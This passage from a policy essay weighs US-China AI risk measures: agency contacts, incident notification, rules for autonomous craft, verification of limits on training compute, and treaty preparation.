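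Outsiders cannot check a promise about what happens inside a command center. Horowitz also expects governments to take more risks with AI when they are less confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Those governments would have the strongest motive to automate, so they would find this text the hardest to accept.

### Standing contacts between AI safety bodies

The alerts need staff to answer them. Two days after the September summit, Yang (2026) wrote in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the channel amounted to an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no technical staff behind it. The defense ministries' telephone link would not be an adequate substitute because officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

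Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department as the American host, since it already runs the risk reduction center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new models under agreements with American laboratories, would provide technical help. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Xiao would begin even more modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

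In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose giving a larger body four tasks: agreeing on definitions, sharing routine information, setting notification procedures and reviewing incidents afterward. A review might matter most after an accident that both sides handled badly.

The contacts would reveal little beyond a few officials' names and duties. The main danger is that the person who answers may be unable to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine American agencies and offices with some role in advanced AI, none of them clearly in charge of evaluating models, and finds similarly unclear responsibilities in China.

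### Ranking the measures

The table orders the measures from least to most demanding, according to the five questions.

| Measure | What does it cover? | Does it limit a core advantage? | What does it force a state to reveal? | Who judges compliance? | What does it cost to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions and severity levels | The terms officials use | No | Which risks it takes seriously | Hardly anyone needs to | Very little |
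| 2. Standing contacts | Calls between agencies | No | A few names and duties | Both sides notice an unanswered call | Working relationships |
| 3. Exercises | A few days a year | No | How it makes decisions | Both sides, if they take part together | Practice |
| 4. Text on human control | Nuclear and major military decisions | Slightly, if it covers warning systems | Nothing | Each government judges itself | Public criticism |
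| 5. Notification clause | Serious incidents | No | Embarrassing failures | Mostly the country that had the incident | The rival's warnings |
| 6. Rules for autonomous craft | Military encounters | Slightly: some surveillance tactics | How the craft behave | Both sides, by watching | Harassment in return |
| 7. Exchange of testing methods | Tests for a few dangerous abilities | Possibly, if a test helps improve a model | What it knows how to measure | Neither side can tell what the other withheld | The rival's methods |

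The order of these measures is a matter of judgment, especially for the last three. It is sometimes better to draft less demanding measures first. Definitions and contacts would change little by themselves, but the notification clause depends on both. The rules for autonomous craft have the best precedent for changing behavior, and crews can see most violations.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for the AI dialogue. The seven former officials among them gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost everything. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect less progress than people who have only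 taken part in unofficial talks.

### Why limits on training are harder

None of these measures would slow the development of more capable models. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. On September 8 Bessent dismissed a pause, arguing that China would not join one.

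The most direct way to slow development is to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a limit would restrict a core advantage of both countries. Data centers also have commercial and military uses, so checking the limit would face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI training and use. They include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. But many of the devices either do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheater.

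One approach would work roughly like this:

1. The country declares a data center and describes the work it does there.
2. A device records a digital fingerprint of each piece of that work. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but the country cannot change the work later without producing a mismatch.
3. Inspectors choose pieces at random.
4. A sealed computer, which experts from both countries have examined, repeats those pieces and reports only whether they match the record and the rules.

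Suppose inspectors could check pieces of a rival's computing work without seeing its models or data. If 1 percent of the pieces belonged to a forbidden training run and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If engineers could build such a system and both governments trusted it, a training limit would involve much less of a trade-off between verification and secrecy than it does now.

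Random checks would miss a data center that a country fails to declare. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, so satellites would have a good chance of finding it. But training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, a cheater could train an equally capable model two years later with about 11,000 chips, which are much easier to hide. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and they would argue about it each time.

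Better verification would not remove the other obstacles to a freeze. The country in the lead would still lose more from it than its rivals would, and a government might not want a freeze even if compliance could be monitored perfectly.

### Critics who expect China to exploit a deal

Kimmel describes American critics who think Beijing gains from the talks themselves, because Washington may postpone new restrictions while the talks last. The critics point to China's record on trade and cyber promises. In 2015 both governments promised not to hack for trade secrets to help their own companies. The promise did not last long, and whether a hack broke it depended on the hacker's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

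This is a strong argument against trading advanced chips for safety promises, a trade Singer also rejects, but a weaker one against a notification clause. If China stays silent about an accident, the United States is in roughly the same position as it would be without the clause, as long as American officials don't take silence as proof that nothing happened. The United States also tightened its chip controls in November 2026 despite the talks. The critics are right that the clause also depends on intent, so it gives each side a right to ask about effects it can observe itself.

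Beijing has a similar suspicion. Xiao complains that Washington asks for talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. He recommends that neither government impose new restrictions just before a meeting.

### Critics who fear false comfort

Yang thinks a hotline is the wrong model for most AI risks. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, but AI models spread across borders through downloads and online services, more like a disease. On this view, the two countries need an early-warning system run by technical experts, and a hotline between two senior officials may make leaders think they already have such a system.

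The partial test ban gives some support to the worry that a modest measure will displace a better one, since it reduced public pressure for a full ban. Elmgren and Koh suggest renewal provisions, which would help if governments used them to ask what the channel had missed. A clause that expires after three years would at least force them to review it. But a modest measure does not have to displace a better one, and the case for warning a rival that an AI agent has stopped its cranes does not depend on whether anyone also builds a disease-style monitoring system.

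MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take almost the opposite position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts to exchange methods without negotiating anything, and would postpone talks on red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. This would protect the exchange from disputes over who had conceded more. But rebuilding trust this way may take a very long time, because cooperation that demands little of either government gives each little evidence about the other's intentions.

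### Preparing an ambitious treaty as well

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, leaders may want much more than a notification clause, and someone should draft those broader measures beforehand.

Some people have started drafting such measures. Plan A, a proposal that Kimmel criticizes as unrealistic, includes declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap the computing power used for training and require monitoring of large chip clusters. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants a smaller bargain that would constrain Chinese development and place modest limits on American AI.

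Preparation could be worthwhile even if such a treaty is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both governments will want deep limits within the next five years, and that a finished draft would in that case raise their chance of reaching a deal from 10 to 30 percent. The draft would add two percentage points to the overall chance of a treaty, and a few dozen specialists could write it. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits the INF Treaty, whose central terms came from an American offer that Moscow had refused six years earlier.

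Kimmel warns that China may see ambitious proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. Such proposals could also delay smaller measures if a government insisted on negotiating everything together, as the Soviet Union did with the hotline until 1963. Drafters can reduce that danger by making the notification clause a separate agreement that does not mention training limits.

The technical work behind an ambitious draft may be its most useful part. American and Chinese engineers could test the sealed computer in a third country, using an old model that neither government needs to protect, and each team could try to cheat the other.
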